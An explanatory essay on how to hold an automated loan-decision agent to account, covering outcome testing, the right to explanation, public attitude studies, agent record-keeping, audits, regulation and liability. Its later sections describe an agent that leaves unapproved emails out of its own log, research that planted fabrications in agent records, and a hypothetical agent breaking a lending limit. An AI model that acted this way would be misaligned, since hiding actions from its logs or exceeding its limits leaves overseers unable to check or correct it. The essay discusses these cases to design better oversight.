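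A decision can also produce the result that seems to confirm it. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail for a defendant who seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. Similarly, if the lender charged risky firms more interest, some would default because of the extra cost, and the risk estimates would look more accurate than they were. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers design many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems. The owner and the minister, however, want to know what a loan would change.

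Wang and her colleagues conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate unless the developer can show how they avoid these flaws. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the developer, but most of these flaws would remain if the lender went back to loan officers, who also have to predict who will repay.

### Replaying old cases and scoring forecasts

Someone who favours judging by results can answer that loans are an unusually hard case. A payment company that screens a million transactions a day screens 30,000 in about 45 minutes. When it blocks a payment, it can text the customer to ask whether the payment was genuine, so it doesn't have to wait two years to find out.

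The lender can also save time by replaying old cases. It gives each new version of the agent the 600 applications whose results it knows, with only the information available when the firms applied. Suppose the new version would refuse 80 of them. The lender might learn in an afternoon that this version would have avoided 22 of the 60 defaults but also refused 58 firms that repaid. It also needs fewer cases to compare the two versions, because both decide the same ones.

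Replay has limits, however. If the new version would lend to a firm that the old one refused, there is no result to check. A language model's training data may include a firm's bankruptcy, so the model could reproduce the result instead of predicting it. Old cases may also differ from new ones. Wang and colleagues describe a bail score built on 1.5 million cases from about 300 places. In some areas that used the score, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the original cases, so the score led courts to detain too many people. Replay also works poorly for an agent that negotiates, because nobody knows how the other side would have answered a different offer.

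Forecasts are another source of early results. If the agent gives 400 borrowers a 9% risk of default, about 36 should default, and 60 would be a clear sign that it underestimates risk. The supervisor can also rate these forecasts with the Brier score. The agent could forecast things that happen sooner than default, such as a firm's sales next quarter. The supervisor could check these forecasts even for some refused firms, if they publish accounts or agree to share them. Bad sales forecasts would be a reason to worry about how the agent judges repayment, though good ones wouldn't prove that it judges repayment well.

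### How soon the results of common decisions appear

The table sorts common decisions roughly by how soon their results appear. Some of the time limits, such as rearrest within two years or graduation within four, come from the systems that Wang and her colleagues studied.

| Decision | When results appear | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent changes a program | Minutes for tests, weeks for complaints | Faults nobody has triggered yet |
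| A bank blocks a card payment | Minutes, if the customer replies | Genuine payments that customers abandon |
| Hospital software warns of sepsis | Hours or days | Whether patients treated early would have become ill |
| A shop's software orders stock | Days or weeks | Sales lost because the shelf was empty |
| An employer hires or rejects someone | Months or years | How rejected applicants would have worked |
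| A court releases or detains a defendant | Up to two years | What detained people would have done |
| A lender grants or refuses a loan | Two years | Whether refused firms would have repaid |
| A college offers help to a struggling student | One to four years | Whether the student needed the help |
| A platform removes a post as hateful | Perhaps never | Nothing, but people disagree about what was right |

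Quick results are useful only if someone collects them. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually becomes apparent within days. In 2017 the American company Epic released a tool to predict it, and hundreds of hospitals installed it over the next five years. Epic claimed that between 76% and 83% of the time, the tool would rate a patient who developed sepsis as riskier than one who didn't. According to Wang and colleagues, an independent study in 2021 found the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. After that study and a series of news reports, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

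## What the person affected is owed, and what people say they want

A supervisor might eventually have enough results to show that the lender's agent makes fewer mistakes than its staff did. The owner of the refused firm might still want to know why the lender said no. Philosophers disagree about whether the lender owes the owner an explanation even if giving one doesn't make any decision more accurate. The public tends to value explanations, but many people would give them up for better decisions, depending on what is being decided.

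### Reasons as a way to plan and object

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its teachers and help decide whom to dismiss. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses the case to argue that people have a right to explanations from unavoidable institutions that have power over them.

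Mashaw argued that giving reasons treats people as capable of understanding and arguing. Vredenburgh argues more specifically that people have an important interest in "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to plan around the rules, object when someone misapplies them, and have a say in what they are. An owner who knows that the lender counts high debts against applicants can pay some off before applying again. One who knows that the lender counted a debt twice can complain, and one who thinks the risk limit is too strict can ask a politician to change it. People can benefit in these ways even if the explanation doesn't make the agent more accurate.

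A right also has to protect people better than the alternatives would. One alternative is to give people evidence that something may be wrong and let them pursue it. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. To see what was wrong with using the test, they would first need to know why the employer thought it was relevant.

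The right must also not impose too great a burden. A detailed personal account of every decision would be expensive to write and hard to read, so Vredenburgh asks institutions only to describe their main rules, say why those rules are appropriate, and tell people what generally leads to a good result. Experts would help people for free. An institution could keep a complex model and explain it with simpler rules that are approximately true.

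That makes the right easier to grant but also weaker. If the owner's firm is an exception to the simple rule, the explanation will be wrong about the case the owner cares about. This kind of explanation works better when the rule itself is at fault. Robodebt, an Australian system for finding overpaid welfare benefits, calculated debts as if people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. It therefore sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work, a mistake much like the one in Michigan. Anyone who knew the rule could see the problem without knowing the details of any case.

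### Explanations for everyone else

*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar 2022) argues that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community. Citizens allow a public body to exercise power within limits, and they can't tell whether it respects those limits if nobody can find out how it decides. Lazar argues that good results are not enough, and compares a society that relies on opaque systems to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person has less control over their life than someone who makes the same choices and understands them.

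On this view, the owner may have no complaint if the refusal was correct, but a taxpayer who can't find out how the lender decides still has one. The lender would have to be able to explain its system to a reasonably competent citizen, or in confidence to the public's representatives if publishing the details would help applicants cheat. It would not have to write to every applicant, and a thorough audit file might satisfy Lazar better than 400 letters.

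Lazar considers the objection that most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. He replies that medicine is unusual in three ways: trials can show whether a treatment works, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. All three conditions are weaker in the loan case. The lender can't observe whether refused firms would have repaid, and it wants to protect its money while the owner wants to borrow it.

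He adds that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. The comparison fits less well for a lender that a legislature created and can close. But legislators also need to know what the agent is doing before they can correct it.

### An accurate decision as a form of respect

The opposing argument starts from the people harmed by mistakes. Suppose the lender can choose between two agents. One wrongly refuses 80 of every 1,000 firms that would have repaid and sends each refused firm a clear explanation. The other wrongly refuses 50 and explains nothing. If the lender chooses the first, 30 more of every 1,000 sound firms go without a loan. Their owners might feel that a correct decision would have shown them more respect than an explanation did.

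Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a right would usually be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to achieve what people want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right. Nobody knows in advance which decisions those are, so a lender would have to explain many sound loan refusals to expose one bad one. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what an explanation costs.

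Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that software has reasons to give. She compares asking for them to asking a cloud why it rained on you. If a system consistently favours the rich, she thinks that is enough to act on, whatever happened inside it. She admits it is unclear how well a focus on results can protect people's control over their own lives. This is a serious gap, because the owner can't learn from an error rate what to change before applying again. Even if the agent has no reasons, the lender has reasons for its risk limit and can state them.

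Requiring explanations could also make decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz argue that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and people can check it. In open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover what matters along the way, they find that these requirements conflict with accuracy. A loan officer who may rely only on what she can prove, for example, might have to ignore a well-founded suspicion about a business plan. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to an explanation, but that legality, fairness or trust can still require one. For a public lender, those grounds might require explanations for most refusals.

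In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) questions whether a more accurate system produces more accurate decisions. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with it. In another experiment, 181 recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

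These results are a good reason to measure the final decision instead of the software alone. They are weaker evidence for explanations, which often fail to help people spot an AI's mistakes, and they don't apply to an agent that decides without staff. Buijsman proposes letting opaque systems support people who can explain the final decision without referring to the system's output.

### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

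The choice between the two agents depends partly on what people would want before they knew how their own case would turn out. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies on this question, with 2,475 participants. Representative samples of Americans and Britons rated the importance of being able to understand an AI's decisions at about 3.7 out of 5, averaged over many uses. In an earlier study, the typical rating was 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising photographs.

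The researchers then varied the details of the same decisions about, for example, who gets a vaccine or a job. People rated an explanation 0.85 points more important when the stakes were higher, and 0.49 points more important when there was scarcity. A loan from a public lender usually involves both high stakes and scarcity.

But people answered differently when they had to choose between explanations and accuracy. The researchers gave 1,344 Americans a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain to a completely explainable AI that was not at all accurate. On average people leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. Other participants had valued explanations most in those same situations.

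The lean toward accuracy was modest compared with how much the answers varied. This is surprising, because an AI that is never accurate is useless however well anyone explains it. Many people seem to have wanted a lot of both. The slider also can't measure how many extra mistakes they would accept for a clear explanation, which the lender would need to know.

### Two citizens' juries

People may answer differently after they have had time to think. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. In each, 18 members of the public spent five days hearing and questioning experts and discussing four possible uses of AI. For each use, the jurors chose between three systems: one that was less accurate than a human expert but fully explainable, one that was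 as accurate as the expert and partly explainable, and one that was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donated kidney | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

High stakes alone can't explain this pattern, because a criminal case can change someone's life as much as a kidney transplant can. In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting organs. In recruitment, they doubted there was a single best person for a job and thought rejected applicants could use an explanation to improve. In criminal justice, some doubted that software could judge whether a person would reoffend, and many worried about biased data. This fits Lazar's view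 that people can tolerate an opaque system when others can verify that it works and everyone wants the same result.

One group defended choosing the unexplained kidney system by comparing it to a lottery: "you just need to know that you won". This argument is good for a patient who gets a kidney, but much weaker for a patient who doesn't, or for the owner of a firm that was refused. The juries heard from a kidney patient and a stroke charity worker, but in the other two cases they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, instead of people the systems would judge. This may have affected the votes.

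The juries did not consider loans, but lending resembles recruitment in that applicants can try again, people disagree about who deserves the loan or the job, and past decisions may have been biased. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that the rules on explanations should differ by field. That seems sensible, although a majority's preference doesn't settle what the lender owes an individual. A juror who doesn't care about explanations can ignore one, so the vote matters mainly when explaining would make decisions worse for others.

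### Why people accept decisions that go against them

The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 about the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, and those who did were more likely to obey the law. Tyler found that fair treatment mattered apart from whether people got the result they wanted. Researchers call this sense of fair treatment procedural justice, and it usually includes having a chance to speak, facing a neutral decision-maker and receiving respect.

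Being heard can make a process seem fairer even when it changes nothing. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, let others comment only after it was final, and gave a third group no chance to comment. The second group thought the process was less fair than the first group did, but fairer than the third group did.

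In an experiment, Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that people who had experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. The effect on trust was not significant among people who strongly blamed outside causes for their result. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but that a hearing and a more understandable decision narrowed the gap.

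### The Dublin experiment and the wrong ruling

According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court ruling made with the help of AI had gone against them. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

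On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

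The people in the experiment had not really lost a case, and people who say they intend to appeal may not do so. Even with an explanation, they still leaned towards appealing, with an average answer above the middle of the scale. But the effect of the explanation is large enough to matter if it also occurs in real courts.

Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks explanations show people that the court takes their concerns seriously. Feeling taken seriously can spare someone a pointless appeal if the ruling is right, but it could also stop them from correcting a wrong one. A general explanation of how the AI works can't reveal a mistake in a particular case, yet it lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the specific recommendation did, so most of the drop probably didn't come from people checking the reasoning and finding it sound.

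To see why this matters, imagine 1,000 people who lose in court, 100 of them wrongly. The numbers of appeals below are invented:

| | Appeals by the 900 who rightly lost | Appeals by the 100 who wrongly lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| An explanation that only reassures | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| An explanation that helps people find mistakes | 360 | 80 | 440 |

Both explanations cut appeals by about a quarter. But among people who wrongly lost their cases, the reassuring explanation leads to 15 fewer appeals and the useful one to 20 more. A court that counted only appeals, or asked only whether people trusted it, could not tell the two explanations apart.

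The lender would have the same problem with complaints. It saves money when fewer owners complain, but it would also lose a cheap way to find faults that an audit sample misses. Vredenburgh wanted explanations to help people object, so for someone who accepts her argument, an explanation that merely calms the owner fails at its purpose.

The lender could test its letters by sending different versions to randomly chosen firms. An independent reviewer would then recheck the files for misread figures and overlooked documents, without knowing which letter each firm received. The better letter would be the one that led more of the wrongly refused owners to complain, even if it also led to more complaints overall.

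## Holding an AI agent to account before the result is known

A reviewer who rechecks the lender's files has to find out what the agent did with each application. If a human loan officer had handled the application, the reviewer might open one file and talk to one person. The agent may have taken thirty steps in two minutes, using software from several companies, and its first loans won't fall due for two years.

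### What agents change

To handle one application, the lender's agent might fetch the firm's accounts, look up its debts, send the figures to a scoring model, compare the estimate with the risk limit and write a letter. If the agent takes 30 such steps, gets each right 99% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are unrelated, it will handle only about 74% of applications without a mistake (0.99³⁰). Many of these mistakes will be harmless, but a reviewer who sees only the letter can't tell which mattered.

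Several companies may each hold part of the evidence. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot (2026) point out that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. The lender's scoring company might hold the data behind the 9% estimate, while the developer of the agent's language model might since have replaced the version the agent used. If the lender's contracts don't give it access to this evidence, it may be too late to ask for it once an owner complains.

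Reviewers also have little time. The lender decides 10,000 applications a year, and each takes 30 steps, which makes about 1,200 steps every working day. Reviewing each step for one minute would take 20 hours a day. But the agent refuses only about 16 applications a day, so the lender could have one employee spend half an hour on each and check them all in eight hours, before the refusals go out. A company that screens a million card payments a day couldn't have one person check even the refusals.

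### What the record has to hold

Cranefield and Oren note that anyone who may have to give an account later needs to decide beforehand what information to keep. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes recording an agent's goals, permissions and settings at the start. The operator would then log every action, tool and intermediate result, and every human approval or override. The paper uses an email agent as an example but offers no evidence yet of how well this record-keeping works.

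Such a log could run to hundreds of lines for one loan and still not show why the lender refused it. Brandes starts from what a reader needs to do with a record: explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. Those four uses lead to ten questions. For the refused loan, the lender's answers might look like this:

| Question | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | The owner claimed that the firm should get a loan of 20,000 euros |
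| Why was the matter not already settled? | Sales fell by a third, but the firm has a new contract |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Three years of accounts, current debts, repayment history, the signed contract |
| Who or what decided? | Version 4.2 of the agent, under the authority of the head of lending |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Refuse if the risk of default is above 6%; the estimate was 9% |
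| What was the result, and how far does it reach? | Refused; this application only |
| What does the result not establish? | That the firm would have defaulted |
| What must stay true for the result to stand? | The sales figures are correct and the 6% limit is in force |
| Can someone work it out again? | Yes, from the saved files and model version, except for the agent's free-text view of the business plan |
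| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | An employee with power to change the decision will consider wrong or missing facts |

Most organisations would probably think of the rule and the material, but they are more likely to forget what the decision does not establish. If the 9% estimate is accurate, 91% of such firms would repay, so a supplier who heard about the refusal and concluded that the firm doesn't pay its debts would usually be wrong.

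### Well formed, specific, true and right

A record can be good in one way and bad in another. Brandes distinguishes four properties:

- It is well formed if the necessary fields are there, contain something and agree with one another. Software can check this.
- It is adequate if the answers are specific enough to use. "We considered all relevant factors" fills a field but helps nobody, and it takes a reader to notice.
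- It is faithful if it is true. Checking this requires evidence from outside the record.
- The decision itself may be right or wrong, whatever the quality of the record.

Brandes tested the limits of automatic checks on invented records. In one, people had disagreed about how to label an item in a dataset. Brandes changed 15 values to turn the dissenting vote into agreement and describe the decision as unanimous. The false record passed every check, and a reader would have found it clear and specific. No check of the record alone could have caught the lie, because a true record of a unanimous vote could look exactly the same. Similarly, if the lender's record lists the signed contract but the agent never opened it, the reviewer has to look outside the record to find out.

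Another of the invented records was truthful, but the decision was wrong. A system applied a rule to a change that researchers made before a clinical trial started, although the rule covered changes made afterward. The automatic checks missed this too, but a reader could find the mistake by comparing two dates in the record. Although a good record can't prevent a bad decision, people who weren't there can use it to discover one.

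Real records may be much worse than these invented ones. Brandes examined 25 platform statements and found that 18 did not explain why the item fell under the rule. The number rises to 24 under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted partway through the coding. None of the statements indicated whether anyone could reproduce the decision. One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

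None of the statements included a way to challenge the decision either. This is less damning because the public database has no field for that information, and platforms have to send it to the user separately.

One author did this work, using a very small sample from a database of more than 4.7 billion statements. No independent person repeated the coding, and no one has tested whether people who get answers to the ten questions find more mistakes. The list is a sensible starting point for the lender, but the case for it rests more on argument than on evidence.

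### What people do to records

People also change their behaviour when they know someone will read the records. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems at work. Of these, 58 reported that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 thought the change was positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful.

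But 23 of the 100 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing information in bulk so that it met their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues warn that people may also delay entries, describe events favourably or falsify records, but they did not count how often each happens. The researchers recruited their respondents online, and most had no more than five years of experience, so 23% is a rough figure. Even so, the supervisor has good reason not to rely on a log that the lender's staff can edit.

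### Checking a claim about an agent

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask when an outsider can check a company's claims about its agent, such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone can test this claim, the firm has to specify the policy, the emails and dates it covers, which records would settle the claim, who writes those records, and what would count as a breach. A more precise claim would be that a person approved every attachment the agent emailed outside the firm in March, along with its recipient.

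In their invented case, an auditor compares the agent's log with two records that the agent does not write. A server stores approvals, and a mail gateway records everything that leaves the firm. The auditor finds four kinds of email:

- For one email, all three records match, and a person approved it seconds before it went out. It met the policy.
- Another went to a press address. The agent's chat window recorded that a user clicked to confirm, but the approval server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, this single email disproves the firm's claim.
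- A third has no approval on record, but the server lost its log for that hour. The auditor can't decide, and should report the lost log as a separate failing.
- The gateway shows a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log. Since a person could have used the same account, the auditor can't tell who sent it.

A tamper-proof log is not enough. With digital signatures and a copy of the log's fingerprint held by someone else, an auditor can detect changes to entries, but not events that nobody entered. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails in March and logs both. If it had also sent an unapproved email and left it out, the log would be the same, so no method that uses only the log can confirm that every email had approval. Zhao and colleagues prove this in general and cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's records. A check for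 tampering within the agent's own log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software caught all 28.

The proof assumes that whoever writes the other record is honest and not controlled by the people who run the agent, which is doubtful if one IT department runs both the agent and the record. Zhao and colleagues have not tried their method on real agents, but it would be easy to apply to the lender. Suppose the lender claims that an employee reviews every refusal before it goes out. In March, the company that delivers its letters counts 333 refusals, but the system where employees sign off their reviews has only 324. If that system's log is complete, the lender's claim is false for nine firms. The supervisor can establish this in April, without knowing whether any of the nine would have repaid.

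### Rules and guidance in late 2026

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. This duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, although the transitional rules may give a state-owned lender longer. The EU said it delayed the duty partly because technical standards were late. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the delay for a general pause. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them.

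The AI Act also requires companies to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A lender that kept them for only six months would delete the record of a two-year loan eighteen months before the loan fell due. Keeping them for two years, plus some time for complaints, would suit the purpose better, though data protection law limits how long the lender can keep personal data.

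In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its guidance. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST has published a concept paper on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorisation, and the government has planned sessions to hear from financial companies, among others. In October, NIST published Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NIST's draft template for documenting AI covers models and datasets but leaves whole systems for later, so it has no set place to describe an approval step. A separate draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, would require logs that reveal tampering. But the minimum it sets for those logs includes the action an agent requested and not details such as the recipient. The lender could meet that minimum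 by logging that its agent made a payment, without recording who received it.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to limit what an agent can do through access controls instead of just telling it what to avoid. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A human should approve actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, and the system should block them if nobody is available. IMDA also suggests measuring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

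In one of the framework's case studies, the software company Dayos scores each type of internal IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically check the agent's work. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own. It needs an engineer's approval for the next 30% and may not handle the riskiest 10%, such as security changes. The companies in the case studies described their own systems, so the cases show that such controls are feasible but are weaker evidence that they prevent harm.

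### The loan agent from launch to repayment

Before launch, the lender's board sets the agent's limits. The agent can lend up to 20,000 euros to a firm whose risk of default is no more than 6%, and the payment system rejects any larger loan. The agent can't change either limit. The lender also tests the agent on old files and arranges access to its suppliers' records.

When a firm applies for a loan, the agent has to state the probability that the firm will repay before anyone acts on the application. It gives the refused firm 91% and another firm 96%. Every evening, the lender sends the supervisor a digital fingerprint of that day's estimates, a short code that would no longer match if someone edited them. The supervisor learns nothing about the firms from the code, but the lender can't revise an estimate two years later without being detected. An outside company numbers the applications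 as they arrive to stop the lender from leaving out embarrassing cases.

The record has to exist before the letter goes out, so that nobody can add better reasons after an owner complains.

The lender then has to decide which actions need a human. IMDA's test of whether an action is reversible is hard to apply to refusals, because the lender can easily reverse one but the owner may be unable to recover from it if wages are due on Friday. A lender that considered only its own costs would review payments and automate refusals. European data protection law discourages this by protecting people from significant decisions that no human has considered. It makes sense to consider the harm to whoever would suffer from the mistake, so an employee should read all 16 refusals a day. For payments, software can check the amount and the account, and a person can look at unusual ones.

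Human review also gives the lender evidence about firms the agent would have refused. If the employee reads the signed contract and approves such a firm, the lender will eventually find out whether it repays. Suppose employees overrule the agent on 200 firms to which it gave an average default risk of 9%, so that 18 would be expected to default. If only 8 do, the employees probably noticed something the agent missed. If 40 do, the lender should question its employees' judgement. These firms are not typical of all refused firms, because employees picked the most promising ones, but their results still provide some evidence.

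During the first two years, the supervisor relies mainly on these records, audits and early signs such as missed payments. After that, the lender can start comparing the agent's estimates with what happened. Suppose the firm that the agent gave a 96% chance of repaying has defaulted. If the estimate was right, about one in 25 such firms would default, so this default alone doesn't discredit it. The lender checks whether the figures in the record were correct, then includes the loan with hundreds of others when comparing estimates with results. The refused firm still has no result, so its owner can judge the decision only by the record.

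### Good records and bad results

Once a loan has fallen due, the supervisor can compare the result with the record. A good record here is one that is true, specific and supports the decision. The responses in the table are what people who would judge the lender by its reasons, by its results or by an audit of its system might recommend:

| | The firm repaid | The firm defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Good record | Reasons: accept the decision. Results: count a success. Audit: continue routine sampling. | Reasons: accept the decision. Results: count a failure, and act if there are too many. Audit: check whether the agent underestimates the risk of similar firms. |
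| Bad record | Reasons: criticise the lender and make it correct its procedure. Results: count a success. Audit: find out how many other files have the same fault. | Reasons: hold the lender responsible for a careless decision. Results: count a failure like any other. Audit: stop the agent from handling similar cases until someone finds the cause. |

The rows separate decisions by their reasons and the columns by their results, so anyone who judges by only one of these ignores the other distinction. The auditor uses both, but mostly to decide where to look next. A refused firm belongs in neither column because it has no result to judge. This is the main practical reason to keep good records, even for someone who cares only about results.

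The supervisor can also use the table to test whether good records go with sound loans. Suppose 570 of the lender's first 600 loans had good records, and 54 of those (9.5%) defaulted. Of the 30 with bad records, 6 (20%) defaulted. That would suggest that bad records go with careless lending, although with so few loans the difference could be chance. If the two rates turned out to be equal over thousands of loans, the records would be a poor guide to how well the agent chooses borrowers. The lender would still owe people reasons for its decisions, but the supervisor should stop treating a good record as a sign of a sound loan.

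### When the two standards conflict

Giving each standard a fixed weight, like the 50/50 split in the forecasting tournament, can produce a score for the lender's managers, but it can't determine what to do about a particular firm.

For a single decision, the record should usually count for more than the results. A business owner whose file contains a wrong sales figure should get a new decision even if the agent is right 95% of the time, because this decision could be one of the other 5%. Likewise, a default doesn't show that an employee was careless to approve the loan. But whether the lender may keep using the agent should depend on results once there are enough of them. If twice as many borrowers default as the agent predicted, the supervisor should make the lender correct the agent or switch it off, even if the files are good.

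The choice is harder when the agent gets good results by breaking a rule. Suppose a fault lets it lend to 40 firms above the 6% limit, and 38 of them repay. The lender should still stop the agent from breaking the limit, because the limit determines how much public money is at risk, and the board is responsible for that. If good results excused the breach, the agent would in effect be setting policy, and nobody could object until the loans came due. Someone who cares about results could argue, perhaps rightly, that the limit was too strict and that enforcing it would only have hurt sound firms, so the lender should also show the board the evidence for raising it.

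This combination lets mistakes build up before anyone sees the results. If the agent makes the wrong decision for three more firms in every hundred than the staff did, it will make about 600 extra mistakes on 20,000 applications before the first loans fall due. Cheng and colleagues recommend giving agents more freedom in stages, as they prove reliable. The lender could start by giving the agent a tenth of its applications, which would limit the extra mistakes to about 60, but it would also collect results ten times more slowly. A stage might last a week for an agent that answers emails, but with two-year loans the lender would have to either wait years or move to the next stage with much weaker evidence.

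### Who pays when the record was sound

Suppose the agent sends 20,000 euros to the wrong firm because two firms have almost the same name. An employee approved the payment, every check passed, and the log is complete. By the time the lender notices, the money is gone, and the right firm has missed a deadline and lost a customer.

If liability depended on carelessness, the firm might get nothing for the lost customer. Strict liability would be a better rule, because the lender chose to use the agent, benefits from it and can insure against its mistakes, while the firm could do nothing to prevent them. IMDA's framework likewise keeps organisations that deploy agents accountable for what the agents do, and advises them to set out their suppliers' obligations in contracts. The firm should not have to work out whether the lender, the scoring company or the model's developer was at fault. The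 lender can pay the firm and then try to recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault, although suppliers often limit their liability by contract.

The lender would still have reasons to keep good records even if they didn't protect it from paying compensation. Cranefield and Oren describe three other remedies, which are putting the error right, punishing those responsible and making sure it doesn't happen again. A sound record could protect the lender and its employees from punishment, even though the lender would still have to pay compensation. It would also help the lender prove which supplier caused the mistake.

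When a record is missing, an auditor shouldn't report a breach for that reason alone, but a court deciding who pays can reasonably put the burden of proof on whoever should have kept the record. Otherwise a lender could save money by losing files. Similarly, under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

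None of this helps much with a refusal that was wrong despite a sound record, because nobody can prove that the firm would have repaid. Since the late 1980s, the United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, without requiring them to show that anyone was careless. A similar fund for refused firms would still need a way to identify those that were wrongly refused. If it paid every refused firm, much of the money would go to firms that would have defaulted. But if no firm is paid, those wrongly refused bear the losses from the agent's mistakes.

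Lending to a random selection of firms just above the risk limit would supply some of the missing results. It would also share the burden of uncertainty more fairly than leaving all of it with refused firms, though the owner of this particular firm might still not be selected for a loan.
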